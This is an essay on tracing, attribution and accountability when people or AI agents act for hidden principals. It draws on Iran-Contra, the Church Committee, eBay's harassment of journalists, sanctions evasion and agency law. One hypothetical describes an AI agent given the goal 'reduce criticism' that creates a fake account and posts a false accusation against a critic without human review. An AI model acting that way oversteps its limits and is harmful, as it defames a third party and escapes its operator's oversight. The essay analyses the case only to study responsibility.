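# Responsibility and deniability when people or AI agents act for hidden principals

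## The parties, and why a principal stays hidden

People, companies and governments do much of their business through others. An owner lets a flat through a letting firm, a ministry buys aircraft through a broker, and a company can act only through the people who work for it. Usually everyone knows whom the visible person is acting for. When they don't and harm follows, the injured person has to find out who else was involved, whether a court will treat the act as theirs, and whether anyone can make them pay. Lawyers, diplomats and detectives have long worked on these problems. They now arise with software too, because an AI agent (an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions with tools, such as sending messages, browsing or running code) can do much of what a hired person does.

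Such an arrangement has three parties. The principal is the person, organisation, state or AI system whose purposes the act is meant to serve. The intermediary is whoever or whatever acts towards others for the principal. The third party is outside the arrangement and either deals with the intermediary or is harmed by it. "Intermediary" is broader than the legal term "agent", which means someone who has the principal's authority to act on its behalf and, within that authority, can bind it to a contract. A hired burglar is an intermediary even though he has no power to bind the principal to a contract.

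The same party can be both an intermediary and a principal. If a client hires a consultancy, the consultancy hires an investigator, and the investigator hires hackers, then the investigator is the consultancy's intermediary and the hackers' principal. A victim who catches the hackers must still trace the chain through the investigator and the consultancy to reach the client, and each party may know only who hired them.

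### Who was behind it, whose act it was, who answers

The question "Who did it?" combines questions of tracing, legal attribution and accountability. Tracing means finding out who is actually behind an act, and it depends on evidence. Legal attribution means treating the act in law as that of a particular person, organisation or state, and it depends on applying rules to that evidence. Accountability means having to explain the act, pay for it or be punished for it. It depends on many other things as well, such as whether a court has jurisdiction, whether the defendant has money, and whether a prosecutor or foreign ministry chooses to pursue the matter.

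Writers on cyberattacks use "attribution" to mean several things. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes technical attribution, the forensic work on an operation's origin, methods and infrastructure, from legal attribution to a state and from political attribution, in which a government publicly declares who was responsible, often based on intelligence. A political attribution cannot by itself justify countermeasures (retaliation that would otherwise be unlawful), because those require a wrongful act that is legally the accused state's own. Canada draws the same distinctions in an official statement collected by the CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Estonia, and adds that states have no obligation to publish the basis for an attribution. Outsiders may therefore hear a confident accusation without seeing the evidence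 for it.

Herbert Lin's paper *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes between attributing an incident to a machine, to the person pressing the keys, and to the adversary ultimately responsible. An investigator can identify the machine and the person and still not know who the principal is.

Each of the three questions can be answered while the others stay open. Suppose investigators prove that a military officer broke into a foreign computer network. They still do not know whose act it was in law. Under the rules that Chen and colleagues set out, an officer who uses official infrastructure to disable another state's power grid commits an act of his own state, even if nobody authorised him. An officer who breaks in purely for private gain acts for himself. The forensic evidence of the intrusion could look much the same in both cases.

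An act can also be legally attributed to a state even if outsiders never learn who ordered it. The conduct of a state's organs, including its military cyber command, is the state's conduct, whatever the rank of the person involved. An intrusion that certainly came from such a command is therefore the state's act in law. Whether the state pays anything is a separate question.

In the *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships of a minefield, although the court could not establish who had laid it. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, and 45 officers and sailors died. Britain alleged that Yugoslav warships had laid the mines at Albania's request or with its acquiescence. The judges found this collusion unproved and called the origin of the mines "a matter for conjecture", but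 they inferred that Albania must have known of the minefield. The minelayers would have needed at least two hours, close to a coast with lookout posts, at a time when Albania was closely guarding those waters. Albania had also protested afterwards about the British fleet but never about the mines. Because Albania had a duty to warn shipping and had done nothing, the court ruled against it by eleven votes to five, leaving the amount of compensation for a later stage.

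### Reasons for staying hidden

Some principals could act openly but stay hidden to get a better price. In the mid-1960s Walt Disney's company wanted tens of thousands of acres in Florida for a resort. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How Disney used shell companies to start its Magic Kingdom* (2016), it bought them through shell companies with names such as Tomahawk Properties and M.T. Lott Co., because owners who knew the real buyer might hold out for a far higher price. Any project that needs adjoining plots faces this risk, since the last owner to sell can block the project and demand more money. The Walt Disney Company says it assembled more than 27,440 acres in 18 months at an average of less than $200 an acre. A newspaper named the buyer in October 1965, and soon after the official announcement a nearby acre sold for $131,000.

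That one sale is a poor measure of what Disney saved, because much of the later price reflected public knowledge that the resort was coming. But the secrecy was still worth having, because the owners would have tried to capture some of that value had they known. They lost the chance to bargain for more, though they were not made to sell at a price they had refused. Concealment of this sort is lawful, and common enough that the law has settled rules for contracts with an undisclosed principal, one whose existence the third party does not know of. Donors who dislike publicity give through lawyers for equally innocent reasons. A company that spreads a smear under a false name also merely prefers to stay hidden, so the preference alone is little guide to whether the act was wrongful.

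Other principals hide because sanctions, a lost licence or a court order bars them from acting. A builder without a licence might take jobs in a licensed friend's name, and a man under an order not to contact his former wife might have a cousin write to her. Disclosure would expose the breach and probably end the dealing, not just raise the price.

In one documented case, the Russian billionaire Suleiman Kerimov worked with GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, to invest $20 million in the United States. The firm's officials visited his estate in France in 2016 to get his personal approval. In April 2018 OFAC, the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, sanctioned him. According to OFAC, GVA Capital kept managing the investment until May 2021 through Kerimov's nephew, whom it knew to be his proxy. In June 2025 OFAC fined the firm $215,988,868, the statutory maximum, for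 violating the sanctions and failing to comply with a subpoena.

GVA Capital, the third party, knew that Kerimov was the principal. His nephew's role kept him out of the formal dealings, which hid him from people who had only the paperwork to go by. A memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss quotes OFAC's warning about "formalistic ownership arrangements that obscure the true parties in interest". The firm's lawyers read the case as a sign that OFAC may now act more readily on evidence of who controls an investment, whatever the ownership documents show.

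Some principals have no legal standing, meaning they cannot hold rights and duties, make contracts, sue or be sued. They need an intermediary even when they have nothing to hide. Examples are a company that its founders have not yet registered and an AI system whose activity requires a lease, a bank account or a signed contract. A court can order a principal like Disney or Kerimov to pay once they are traced, but no court can order an AI system to do anything, so anyone seeking accountability has to turn to the people and companies around it.

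### The company and its critic

Suppose a company wants a critic discredited because her articles, which are largely accurate, have driven away customers. A month later, a series of anonymous posts falsely accuses her of taking money from a competitor. Two of her clients drop her, and the company's name appears nowhere. The three versions below differ only in the intermediary.

**(a) An employee.** A manager tells an employee that somebody ought to deal with the company's critic, and the employee posts a smear against her from an account in an invented name. Can the critic trace the account to the employee, and then to the manager? If the manager meant that someone should send her a polite letter, is the smear still the company's act? Is the employee alone responsible, or is the manager or the company responsible too?

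In 2019, the head of eBay's security team, Jim Baugh, and six others harassed Ina and David Steiner, a Massachusetts couple whose newsletter covered eBay. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *eBay Inc. to Pay $3 Million in Connection with Corporate Cyberstalking Campaign* (2024), they sent the couple live insects, a funeral wreath and a bloody pig mask, and travelled to their town to put a GPS tracker on their car. The campaign arose from communications between Baugh and senior executives whom the newsletter had annoyed. All seven were convicted, and Baugh was sentenced to 57 months in prison. eBay accepted responsibility for its employees' actions (Michigan Public, 2024) and paid a criminal penalty of $3 million, the most that the statutes allowed.

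It is less clear what eBay's leaders intended. eBay said in 2020 that it had known nothing of the campaign until the police got in touch, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *7 former eBay employees charged in harassment campaign against journalists*. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the chief executive at the time, Devin Wenig, had said he wanted Ina Steiner "taken down". Wenig denied any knowledge of the scheme, and his lawyers said he had meant lawful action only. He was not among the seven people prosecutors charged. In July 2026, he agreed to pay $2 million of a $48.7 million civil settlement with the couple, and a further $1 million to charity, as Willingham (2026) reported in *eBay will pay nearly $50 million*. A trial had been due in January 2027, but the dispute over what he meant will now not go to a jury.

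**(b) An outside fixer.** The company pays a consultant for "reputation work" and asks for no details. The consultant passes the job to someone else, who writes the posts. If each participant knows only his own client, how far up the chain can the critic trace the posts? Is the smear the company's act because the company paid, or only if it knew about the smear or gave instructions? If the writer goes to prison and the consultant closes his firm, has anyone answered for the company?

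An American criminal case is similar, though the decisive facts are unproven. Starting in 2016, hackers broke into the e-mail of campaigners who wanted to hold Exxon Mobil accountable for climate change. Grist's *They wanted to hold Exxon accountable. Then they got hacked* reports that researchers at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group, traced the phishing messages to a hack-for-hire group in India. Aviram Azari, an Israeli private investigator, pleaded guilty in 2022 to managing hacking projects, for which clients had paid him more than $4.8 million over almost five years. He denied knowing which client was behind the hacking of the Exxon campaigners.

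Prosecutors have since charged a second investigator, Amit Forlit, whom Britain extradited to the United States in 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Accused hacker of climate activists extradited to US for trial*). A lawyer for the US government said that a Washington lobbying firm commissioned the hacking for a Texas oil company that wanted to discredit people involved in climate litigation (Michigan Public, 2025). The Justice Department named neither firm, but Forlit's own lawyer identified them in a court filing as DCI Group and ExxonMobil. Both companies deny involvement, and DCI says the government has told it that it is not under investigation. Forlit has pleaded not guilty. After newspapers published details of a stolen meeting agenda, Exxon quoted the agenda in its court filings. That is evidence that Exxon benefited from the theft and perhaps that it had a motive, but a company can use a published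 document without having had any part in stealing it.

**(c) An AI agent.** Someone in the marketing department gives an AI agent access to e-mail and social media accounts and the goal "reduce criticism". This makes the company the operator, the person or organisation that deploys an AI agent and sets its goal. The agent looks up the critic, opens an account in an invented name and publishes the false accusation, though it could have answered customers' complaints instead. Nobody at the company reads the posts before they appear.

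The critic may not be able to trace the invented name to the AI agent, or the agent to the company. Records of what the agent did may exist, but it is unclear who holds them and who can compel their release. It is also unclear whether the accusation is the company's act when no human being chose it or even thought of it. Chen and colleagues touch on this difficulty when discussing states, observing that systems running with little or no human intervention obscure the human agency on which responsibility has traditionally rested. The AI agent has no money to pay damages and no liberty to lose, so if someone must answer, the question is whether it should be the company, the employee who typed the two words, or the model provider, the business that runs the underlying AI model and holds its users' account records.

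## How principals make their involvement deniable

Deniability is a principal's ability to deny involvement in an act without the available evidence proving otherwise. It depends more on what other people can prove than on what the principal did, and a principal can influence that evidence in advance. The manager who remarks that somebody ought to deal with the company's critic has already made involvement harder to prove, perhaps without meaning to. Governments do this deliberately, and the American methods are unusually well documented because congressional inquiries in 1975 and 1987 obtained documents and questioned officials.

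The phrase "plausible denial" grew out of NSC 10/2, a directive the US National Security Council issued on 18 June 1948 to put the CIA in charge of covert operations. Officials were to plan each operation so that American responsibility was not evident to "unauthorized persons" and so that the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility" if outsiders uncovered it, according to the directive's definition as quoted in *U.S. Covert Actions and Counter-Insurgency Programs*, a note from the State Department's Office of the Historian. The directive covered propaganda, sabotage and help for guerrillas, among other things, but excluded open fighting by recognised military forces.

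The council took similar care with its own paperwork and money. A covering note in the copy that the CIA (1994) reprinted suggests that members return the directive to the executive secretary's office for filing. According to the Office of the Historian, the CIA got the job partly because it controlled funds it could spend without vouchers, which kept the risk of exposure in Washington low.

The 1948 definition protected the United States against outsiders, which required officials to keep proof from foreigners. By the time a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the CIA, officials were also using the doctrine to protect presidents from their own government's decisions. This required keeping proof from Congress, from one another and sometimes from the president. The Church Committee's *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (1975) found that subordinates had left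 their superiors partly uninformed so that the superiors could deny knowledge.

### Goals in place of orders

In the summer of 1960, officials in Washington feared that Patrice Lumumba, prime minister of the newly independent Congo, would align his country with the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower voiced strong concern about him at a National Security Council meeting on 18 August. A week later an adviser, Gordon Gray, told the Special Group, the small committee that approved covert operations, that the president felt strongly about the need for "very straightforward action". The group agreed not to rule out any particular kind of activity that might help get rid of Lumumba. On 26 August Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, cabled the agency's officer in the Congolese capital that Lumumba's removal was an urgent and prime objective. He authorised the officer to spend up to $100,000 on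 crash programmes when he had no chance to consult headquarters. If the ambassador preferred not to be consulted and time was short, the officer could act on his own authority. A month later the CIA delivered poison to its station there.

Read literally, Dulles's cable authorised only Lumumba's removal from office. Richard Bissell, who ran the CIA's covert operations, testified that he took it as an indirect way of saying the president wanted Lumumba killed. The Church Committee thought it likely that Dulles had understood Eisenhower's remarks as permission for an assassination, but other officials gave testimony to the contrary, and the minutes were unclear. One staff member at the August meeting believed he had heard the president give the order, but he was recalling it fifteen years later, and the committee had no transcript to check. The committee found no evidence that anyone used the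 poison. Lumumba's Congolese opponents captured him that December, and he died in the custody of a breakaway province.

The Church Committee suggested that people with a background in covert work may have taken urgent language to mean killing when their colleagues did not. Vague wording is useful to a principal because the listener understands it but an outsider cannot prove what he understood. It is also dangerous, because a listener may mistake a complaint for an order. The eBay case left a similar doubt about what the chief executive had meant. The committee also saw a risk that a president might miss the meaning of a veiled report and so never learn what his subordinates were planning.

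Once a principal's goal is well known, subordinates may not need even a hint. In 1984 Congress cut off military funding for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. President Reagan told his staff to find a way to keep them together "body and soul", as the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1987) recount. Oliver North, an officer on the National Security Council staff, ran the secret effort. When the administration also began selling missiles to Iran, hoping to free American hostages, North proposed spending some of the profit on the contras. John Poindexter, the national security adviser, approved the idea in February 1986 and did not tell the president.

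Poindexter explained why in testimony printed in the Los Angeles Times' *The Iran-Contra Hearings* (1987). He said he was convinced that Reagan would have agreed, but made "a very deliberate decision not to ask the President" to give him "some future deniability" if the story leaked. He said he managed subordinates by choosing good people, giving them objectives and broad authority, asking for general reports and leaving the details to them. Many honest managers work this way, so the method is hard to recognise as concealment.

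Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel who later investigated the affair, found the same division between purpose and detail among more senior officials. In his summary, reprinted as *Reagan/Bush Iran/Contra Scandal* (1993), he reported little evidence that members of the National Security Council knew of most of the operations in support of the contras. He also found no evidence that any of them had opposed the policy of sustaining the contras despite Congress's limits.

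### Layers and divided knowledge

The law now barred the CIA from running the contra operation, so North recruited Richard Secord, a retired air force general. Secord and his associate Albert Hakim set up a private organisation they called "the Enterprise", which had its own aircraft, pilots, airfield, ship and Swiss bank accounts. For 16 months it worked largely at North's direction. The Enterprise kept the work away from agencies that had to report to Congress. It also let the government deny involvement. After one of Secord's planes was shot down over Nicaragua in October 1986, Reagan and his spokesmen told the public that the government had no connection with the flight or with its captured American crewman.

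Other intelligence services have used criminals as their outermost intermediaries. CIA officers enlisted underworld figures in their plots to kill Fidel Castro and decided not to inform the Special Group. RUSI's *Covert Wars, Criminal Gangs, and the ‘New Threat’ Environment* describes a murder-for-hire plot that Iran's intelligence ministry developed against an Iranian dissident. The United States charged three people over the plot in January 2024. A hired criminal already makes his living from crime, so if the police catch him, there is a ready explanation that doesn't involve the state.

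Intermediaries protect a principal better when each of them knows little. In Iran-Contra, officials in the same administration kept secrets from each other. Poindexter asked North to keep some matters from William Casey, the director of the CIA, and all three kept others from George Shultz, the secretary of state. Langhorne Motley, an assistant secretary of state, assured Congress that the administration was not asking other countries for money. His colleagues had hidden the contributions from him. Someone who denies the truth sincerely is more convincing than a liar and runs no risk of a perjury charge. Motley's successor, Elliott Abrams, professed ignorance of the help that American officials were giving North. He later said that he had been "careful not to ask North lots of questions".

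Formal committees can serve the same purpose. The Church Committee described the Special Group and its successor, the 40 Committee, as "circuit breakers" that spared presidents from considering covert action in the Oval Office. Presidents could also bypass them, as Richard Nixon did in 1970 when he told the CIA not to consult the 40 Committee about its efforts to provoke a coup in Chile. This excluded officials who might have objected, but investigators could trace the instruction directly to him.

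### Records, and someone to take the blame

An intermediary wants proof that somebody authorised the act, while the principal would often prefer that no proof existed. In late 1985, after becoming involved in a missile shipment to Iran, the CIA prepared a formal authorisation for Reagan to sign retroactively. Poindexter told the committees that it was a "cover-your-ass" effort. The document described a plain exchange of arms for hostages, and Poindexter tore it up on 21 November 1986, as the attorney general's inquiry began, to spare the president embarrassment.

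North shredded papers on the diversion of the Iranian money but missed a memorandum, which a Justice Department official found. Until then, two witnesses had sat in on each interview held by the attorney general, Edwin Meese, and someone had taken careful notes. After the discovery, Meese questioned Poindexter, Casey and three other senior figures alone and without notes. In a chapter of his report republished by the Federation of American Scientists, Walsh concluded that North's destruction of records had removed any possible documentary proof of whether Reagan knew. That left Poindexter as the only source of direct evidence, and he said he had not told Reagan.

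Intermediaries also know things that could serve as evidence. In 1970, Chilean plotters in contact with the CIA killed General René Schneider, the head of Chile's army. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the CIA later paid $35,000 in "hush money" to help the killers flee and to conceal its own role, and it withheld the records from the Church Committee.

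Principals can also arrange in advance for someone else to take the blame. North testified that Casey had proposed a "fall guy" plan under which North and, if necessary, Poindexter would take responsibility. *Declassification of Report* (Raul, 1987), part of a White House file on the inquiry's draft report, records North's account of how the plan failed. North said he had been ready to resign in disgrace for the president's sake, but when an independent counsel was appointed and the order named only him, he hired a lawyer and decided to protect himself. Casey had died by the time of the hearings and could not respond. The file adds that there was no evidence that Reagan knew of the plan or condoned it.

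These precautions kept the congressional committees from establishing whether Reagan had known of the diversion, as the committees acknowledged, but did much less to protect him from blame. The majority held that ultimate responsibility lay with the president, because if he did not know what his advisers were doing, he should have. They added that he had created or at least tolerated an atmosphere in which his staff felt sure they were carrying out his policies. The dissenting minority accepted Reagan's view that there had been only "mistakes", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Puts Ultimate Iran Blame on Reagan*.

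### Blame avoidance in ordinary organisations

Most organisations arrange their affairs with blame in mind, even if they never use spies or destroy records. In *The Blame Game* (2011), Christopher Hood, a British scholar of public administration, describes three kinds of strategy that officials use to avoid it. He argues that people blame someone when they see an avoidable harm and a person or body responsible for it. Officials can therefore dispute the harm with presentational strategies, such as excuses and well-timed announcements. Agency strategies move formal responsibility to somebody else by delegation, reorganisation or contracting out. Policy strategies set rules and routines that leave little room for personal judgement, so that an employee can say he followed the procedure.

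Hiring a consultant for "reputation work" is an agency strategy in this sense. The company need not intend a smear. It may have hired the consultant for their expertise and found later that it could also blame them. Hood's account covers arrangements that are entirely public. Deniability usually involves hiding a connection between two parties, but a minister who creates an independent agency makes the connection public and disputes only how much responsibility it implies.

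Delegating to avoid blame works less well when the principal keeps interfering. In 1995 the British home secretary, Michael Howard, dismissed Derek Lewis, the head of the Prison Service, after a damning report on prison escapes. Howard maintained that he was accountable for policy and Lewis for operations. Lewis replied that Howard had meddled in operations all along. Every such instruction gives the subordinate evidence of the principal's involvement to produce later, so a principal who delegates to avoid blame has to really give up some control.

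### Denials that nobody believes

The 1948 doctrine assumed that a denial should be plausible. In *Grey is the new black*, Cormac and Aldrich (2018) argue that many covert acts never met that standard and that fewer do now, because of changes in technology and the media and the growing use of special forces and private military companies. Governments have continued to carry out such acts anyway. Cormac and Aldrich conclude that leaders embrace "implausible deniability" for the ambiguity it creates, and they propose defining covert action as unacknowledged interference in the affairs of others. Under this definition, an operation can be widely known and still be covert if its sponsor does not acknowledge it.

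A state may go on denying what everyone knows partly because the denial is meant for particular people. North testified that the press in the Soviet Union, Cuba and Nicaragua knew all about his operation. The governments that gave money knew too. The operation was hidden from Congress, which could have stopped it. Its purpose was to get around an American law, so the enemy's knowledge did it little harm.

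Austin Carson, a political scientist, argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that rival governments may also keep each other's secrets to stop a war from spreading. Soviet pilots in planes without Soviet markings fought American aircraft in the Korean War. American leaders knew and kept quiet. If they had announced it, the public might have demanded retaliation against the Soviet Union, and Soviet leaders would have found it harder to back down. By staying silent, both governments could treat the war as confined to Korea. Carson therefore sees the denial as partly a message to the rival, who can see through it and learns that the other side also wants limits.

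That explanation works only if the rival has reasons to go along with the denial. Nicaragua had none in 1986, when it held a living American crewman and stood to gain from publicity. Russia's recent operations in Europe are a harder case. In *Crisis of Secrecy*, de Buchet (2025) argues that the Kremlin exploits the ambiguity of attacks that others can identify but it does not acknowledge. She also finds that better attribution has significantly improved NATO's collective response, so open secrecy has a drawback for the side that practises it. A denial can still delay a response, give reluctant allies an excuse for inaction and force the accuser to choose between revealing its intelligence sources and asking others to trust it. It also means that a victim seeking a legal remedy must prove the connection under the tests of state responsibility.

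A company gains some of the same benefits even when nobody believes its denial. The critic must still assemble evidence that will satisfy a court, and clients who would rather not change supplier can point to the company's statement.

### Chosen ignorance in law

If ignorance were always a defence under laws that require knowledge, principals could escape liability by arranging not to know. American courts address this with the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats some people who avoided learning the truth as though they had known it. The Supreme Court set out the modern definition in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011).

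SEB, a French company, held an American patent on a fryer. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought one of SEB's fryers in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent marking, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patent, without telling him that it was a copy. He found no problem. Pentalpha sold the fryers to companies that resold them in the United States, and SEB sued it for inducing infringement. The court held that inducing infringement requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe a patent.

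The court held Pentalpha liable by eight votes to one. A defendant is wilfully blind if he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately acts to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha's president knew that products made for foreign markets usually lack American markings, and the court could see no reason for keeping the lawyer uninformed except to let the company claim ignorance later. Using a legal opinion to support such a claim closely resembles what Poindexter called future deniability.

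The definition excludes both carelessness and recklessness, by which the court meant knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk and going ahead. A client who only feels uneasy about his consultant does not yet believe that wrongdoing is highly probable. It is also debatable when silence counts as a deliberate action, since people have many innocent reasons for not asking questions. A principal whose subordinates shield him without being asked has taken no action, so if Poindexter's testimony was accurate, the doctrine would not have applied to Reagan over the diversion.

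Even where it applies, wilful blindness substitutes only for knowledge. It does not show that the principal gave an order, and it generally does not satisfy a law that requires a purpose to cause the harm. Justice Anthony Kennedy, the lone dissenter, objected that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not widen a statute by analogy. His objection has force, but accepting it would have let Pentalpha benefit from briefing its lawyer badly. The injured party does not need the doctrine where a law already makes carelessness sufficient.

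### Control against exposure

Every method described so far reduces the principal's control. The Church Committee found that American officials had overestimated their ability to control coup leaders. In the Dominican Republic, they passed weapons to opponents of the dictator Rafael Trujillo, then tried and failed to call off his assassination in 1961. The Enterprise kept most of the profits from the Iranian arms sales, which North and Poindexter said they did not know. Hakim, who hoped to do business in Iran, negotiated a nine-point hostage plan as an unofficial envoy. Without clearing it with the president and against American policy, North and Secord told the Iranians that the United States would defend Iran against Soviet aggression.

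A small calculation shows how a principal might weigh the two dangers. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose that exposure would cost the principal 100 units, that an intermediary who goes astray would cost it 40, and that the act is worth 35. The expected cost is then

(chance of exposure × 100) + (chance the intermediary goes astray × 40).

Tight direction means detailed instructions and frequent reports. It keeps the intermediary in line but leaves evidence. Loose direction does the reverse.

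| Direction | Chance of exposure | Chance of going astray | Expected cost | Value less cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 + 20 = 30 | +5 |
| Tight | 0.4 | 0.1 | 40 + 4 = 44 | −9 |

In this example, the principal goes ahead only if it can direct the intermediary loosely, so the act would not take place without deniability. The intermediary is also five times as likely to go astray under loose direction as under tight direction.

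Modest changes would reverse this result. The act would no longer be worthwhile for the principal if better tracing raised the chance of exposure under loose direction from 0.1 to above 0.15, or if a court or regulator made the principal pay more than 50 units, instead of 40, each time an intermediary went astray. The second remedy requires no proof of what the principal knew, but someone must still trace the principal to collect the payment.

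The model leaves out several things that matter. It treats the two dangers as separate, although an intermediary who goes astray attracts attention and so makes exposure more likely. It assigns the same loss to every exposure, although a principal caught giving written orders usually fares worse than one caught dropping a hint, which makes loose direction more attractive than it appears in the table. The value of the act stays at 35 however badly the intermediary performs it. Harm to third parties counts only to the extent that it hurts the principal, so the critic's lost clients are not included. Apart from a chance of going astray, the intermediary has no will of its own in the model. It cannot refuse the job, demand a written order or, like North, change its mind about taking the blame.

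## What agency law does when the principal is hidden or does not exist

Agency law determines when one person's dealings bind another and when one person must pay for another's wrong. Several of its rules apply regardless of what the principal knew, so a principal who carefully avoided learning the details may still have to pay.

In the United States, the usual starting point is the *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow the institute's summaries but need not. Under section 1.01, agency arises when one person shows another that she wants him to act on her behalf and subject to her control, and he agrees. He then owes her a duty of loyalty. A shopkeeper who buys stock from a wholesaler and resells it is not the wholesaler's agent, because he trades for himself. Only people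 and organisations can be agents in this sense. Kleinberger (2011) writes that this excludes computer programs, even those that do an intermediary's job.

Two parties can be principal and agent even if they call their relationship something else. Lord Pearson said in a 1968 House of Lords case that people who have agreed to what amounts to agency have consented to it even if they "have professed to disclaim it". Mr Justice Leggatt relied on this in a 2016 judgment, extracted in legalguide.ie's *Principal & Third Party*. A man who had signed a ship charter testified that he had meant to contract on behalf of his own company alone. Leggatt held that this private intention was irrelevant and that a court should consider what the supposed principal and agent had communicated to each other. A clause declaring that a consultant is nobody's agent would therefore count for little if he and his client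 behaved as agent and principal.

### Authority, and the supplier who never heard of the owner

An agent has actual authority when he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants him to take a particular step. The agent's reasonable understanding matters more than the principal's private intention, so a hint can give him authority.

Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for a principal, and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. If a company calls a man its purchasing manager, suppliers can usually hold the company to his orders, even if his boss has privately told him to spend no more than £1,000.

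Someone who has never heard of the principal cannot rely on apparent authority, because she has no belief about the principal's wishes and the principal has shown her nothing. Without another rule, a hidden owner could forbid his manager to buy on credit, keep the goods when the manager did so anyway, and refuse to pay.

An English court dealt with a hidden principal in *Watteau v. Fenwick*, decided in December 1892 and reported the next year. A firm of brewers owned a beerhouse in Stockton-on-Tees and had kept on the previous owner, Humble, as manager. His name stayed over the door and on the licence. The brewers forbade him to buy anything for the business except bottled ales and mineral waters. Over some years he nevertheless bought cigars and Bovril, a beef extract, on credit from Watteau, who knew nothing of the brewers. When Watteau found out about the brewers, he sued them, and a county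 court awarded him £22 12s. 6d.

The brewers appealed, arguing that they had never presented Humble to anyone as their agent, but they lost. Mr Justice Wills held that a principal is liable for all acts within the authority an agent of that kind usually has, whatever limits the two have agreed between themselves. Otherwise, he reasoned, a secret limit would defeat the claim of anyone who dealt with an agent and learned only later that the agent had a principal.

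Judges and scholars have attacked the decision ever since, as Rogers recounts in *A Case harshly treated?*. Wills had compared the brewers to a dormant partner, who takes no visible part in a business but is still liable for its debts. Critics reply that partnership is a different relationship and that Wills overlooked earlier decisions that went against his view. The English judge Thomas Bingham said in 1984 that he would be "extremely wary" of applying the doctrine, "if it exists". In 1990 a Canadian appeal judge ruled that it was not part of his province's law. Another fair complaint is that Watteau got more than he had bargained for, since he had trusted only Humble and could still have sued him.

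Rogers nevertheless thinks the result was right, though the reasoning was poor. He cites Tettenborn's point that the brewers had put Humble in a position where he seemed to own the business. He also cites Cohen's argument that if Watteau had lost, hidden principals could hire insolvent agents to order goods, call the orders unauthorised and secretly share the proceeds. Nothing suggests that the brewers did this, but a supplier could rarely prove such a scheme, and the brewers could have protected themselves by painting their own name over the door. Rasmusen (2004) defends the liability of undisclosed principals on similar grounds, starting from the principle that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply.

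American law now reaches much the same result through narrower rules. The institute's 1958 Restatement had recognised an "inherent agency power", by which an agent could bind a principal without actual or apparent authority. The 2006 version dropped the idea because, as its lead drafter DeMott explains in *The Contours and Composition of Agency Doctrine*, it risked making principals liable even to third parties who had notice that the agent lacked authority. Section 2.06 instead provides two rules for undisclosed principals. A principal who has notice of what the agent is doing, and that others might rely on it to their detriment, must take reasonable steps to tell them the facts. An undisclosed principal also cannot rely on private instructions that give the agent less authority than a third party would reasonably have assumed had the principal been disclosed. To apply the second rule to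 the beerhouse, a judge would ask whether a cigar seller who saw the brewers' name over the door would have expected their manager to buy cigars, and the seller probably would have.

### One unpaid order

Suppose Reed orders £10,000 of shelving for a company called Northgate, which has authorised the purchase. The supplier delivers, but nobody pays. Under the American rules, whom the supplier can sue depends on what Reed told it when he placed the order.

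| What Reed says | Northgate is | Can the supplier sue Northgate? | Can the supplier sue Reed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is for Northgate" | a disclosed principal | Yes | Usually not |
| "This is for a client", without a name | an unidentified principal | Yes | Usually yes |
| Nothing about anyone else | an undisclosed principal | Yes | Yes |

When Reed names Northgate, the supplier can check Northgate's finances and decide whether to trust it. Reed is not liable on the contract, so if Northgate goes bankrupt, the supplier bears the loss. When Reed mentions an unnamed client, the supplier can check only Reed's finances, so the law presumes that it relied on him as well as the client. When he mentions no one, the supplier thinks he is the buyer and can hold him to the contract. If it later discovers Northgate, it can pursue Northgate too, although it can collect the £10,000 only once.

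Northgate can also enforce the contract in all three versions, for example by suing over faulty shelves, which is odd when the supplier has never heard of Northgate. Leggatt conceded that the doctrine conflicts with the modern English approach to contracts, under which a party's undisclosed intentions normally have no effect, but thought it too well established to change. English law reduces the unfairness to the supplier in two ways, which Lord Lloyd listed in a 1994 judgment that Leggatt quoted. The supplier can use against Northgate any defence it has against Reed, so if Reed had agreed to late delivery, Northgate could not sue over the delay. Northgate also cannot enforce the contract if its terms or the circumstances in which it was made show that Reed was to be the only buyer.

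A supplier who knows of both the agent and the principal may have to choose which one to hold liable, but English courts do not readily find that it has chosen. In a 1964 case, also in legalguide.ie's collection, a seller threatened both with proceedings and then sued the principal, which went into liquidation. The Court of Appeal allowed the seller to pursue the agent after all, because it had never withdrawn its threat against him.

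A seller who did not know of the principal has fared worse. Suppliers to an Irish public house had won a judgment against David Gibson, who seemed to own it, but had not been paid when they learned that he ran it for his father. In 1894 a county court held that the judgment against the son barred any claim against the father, though the judge said he would rather have decided otherwise. A hidden principal could therefore escape liability because the seller traced him too late. Under section 6.09 of the current American Restatement, however, a judgment against the agent or the principal discharges the other only to the extent that it is paid.

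### Lies, unwelcome buyers and late approval

An agent may usually stay silent about a principal, but lying about one can allow the other party to cancel the contract. Under section 6.11 of the Restatement, the third party may cancel if the agent falsely denied acting for anyone and the principal or the agent had notice that the third party would not have dealt with the principal. A Florida landowner who would have refused Disney at any price could use this rule if Disney's buyer had lied to him. The rule is a poor fit for an owner who would have sold to Disney for more money.

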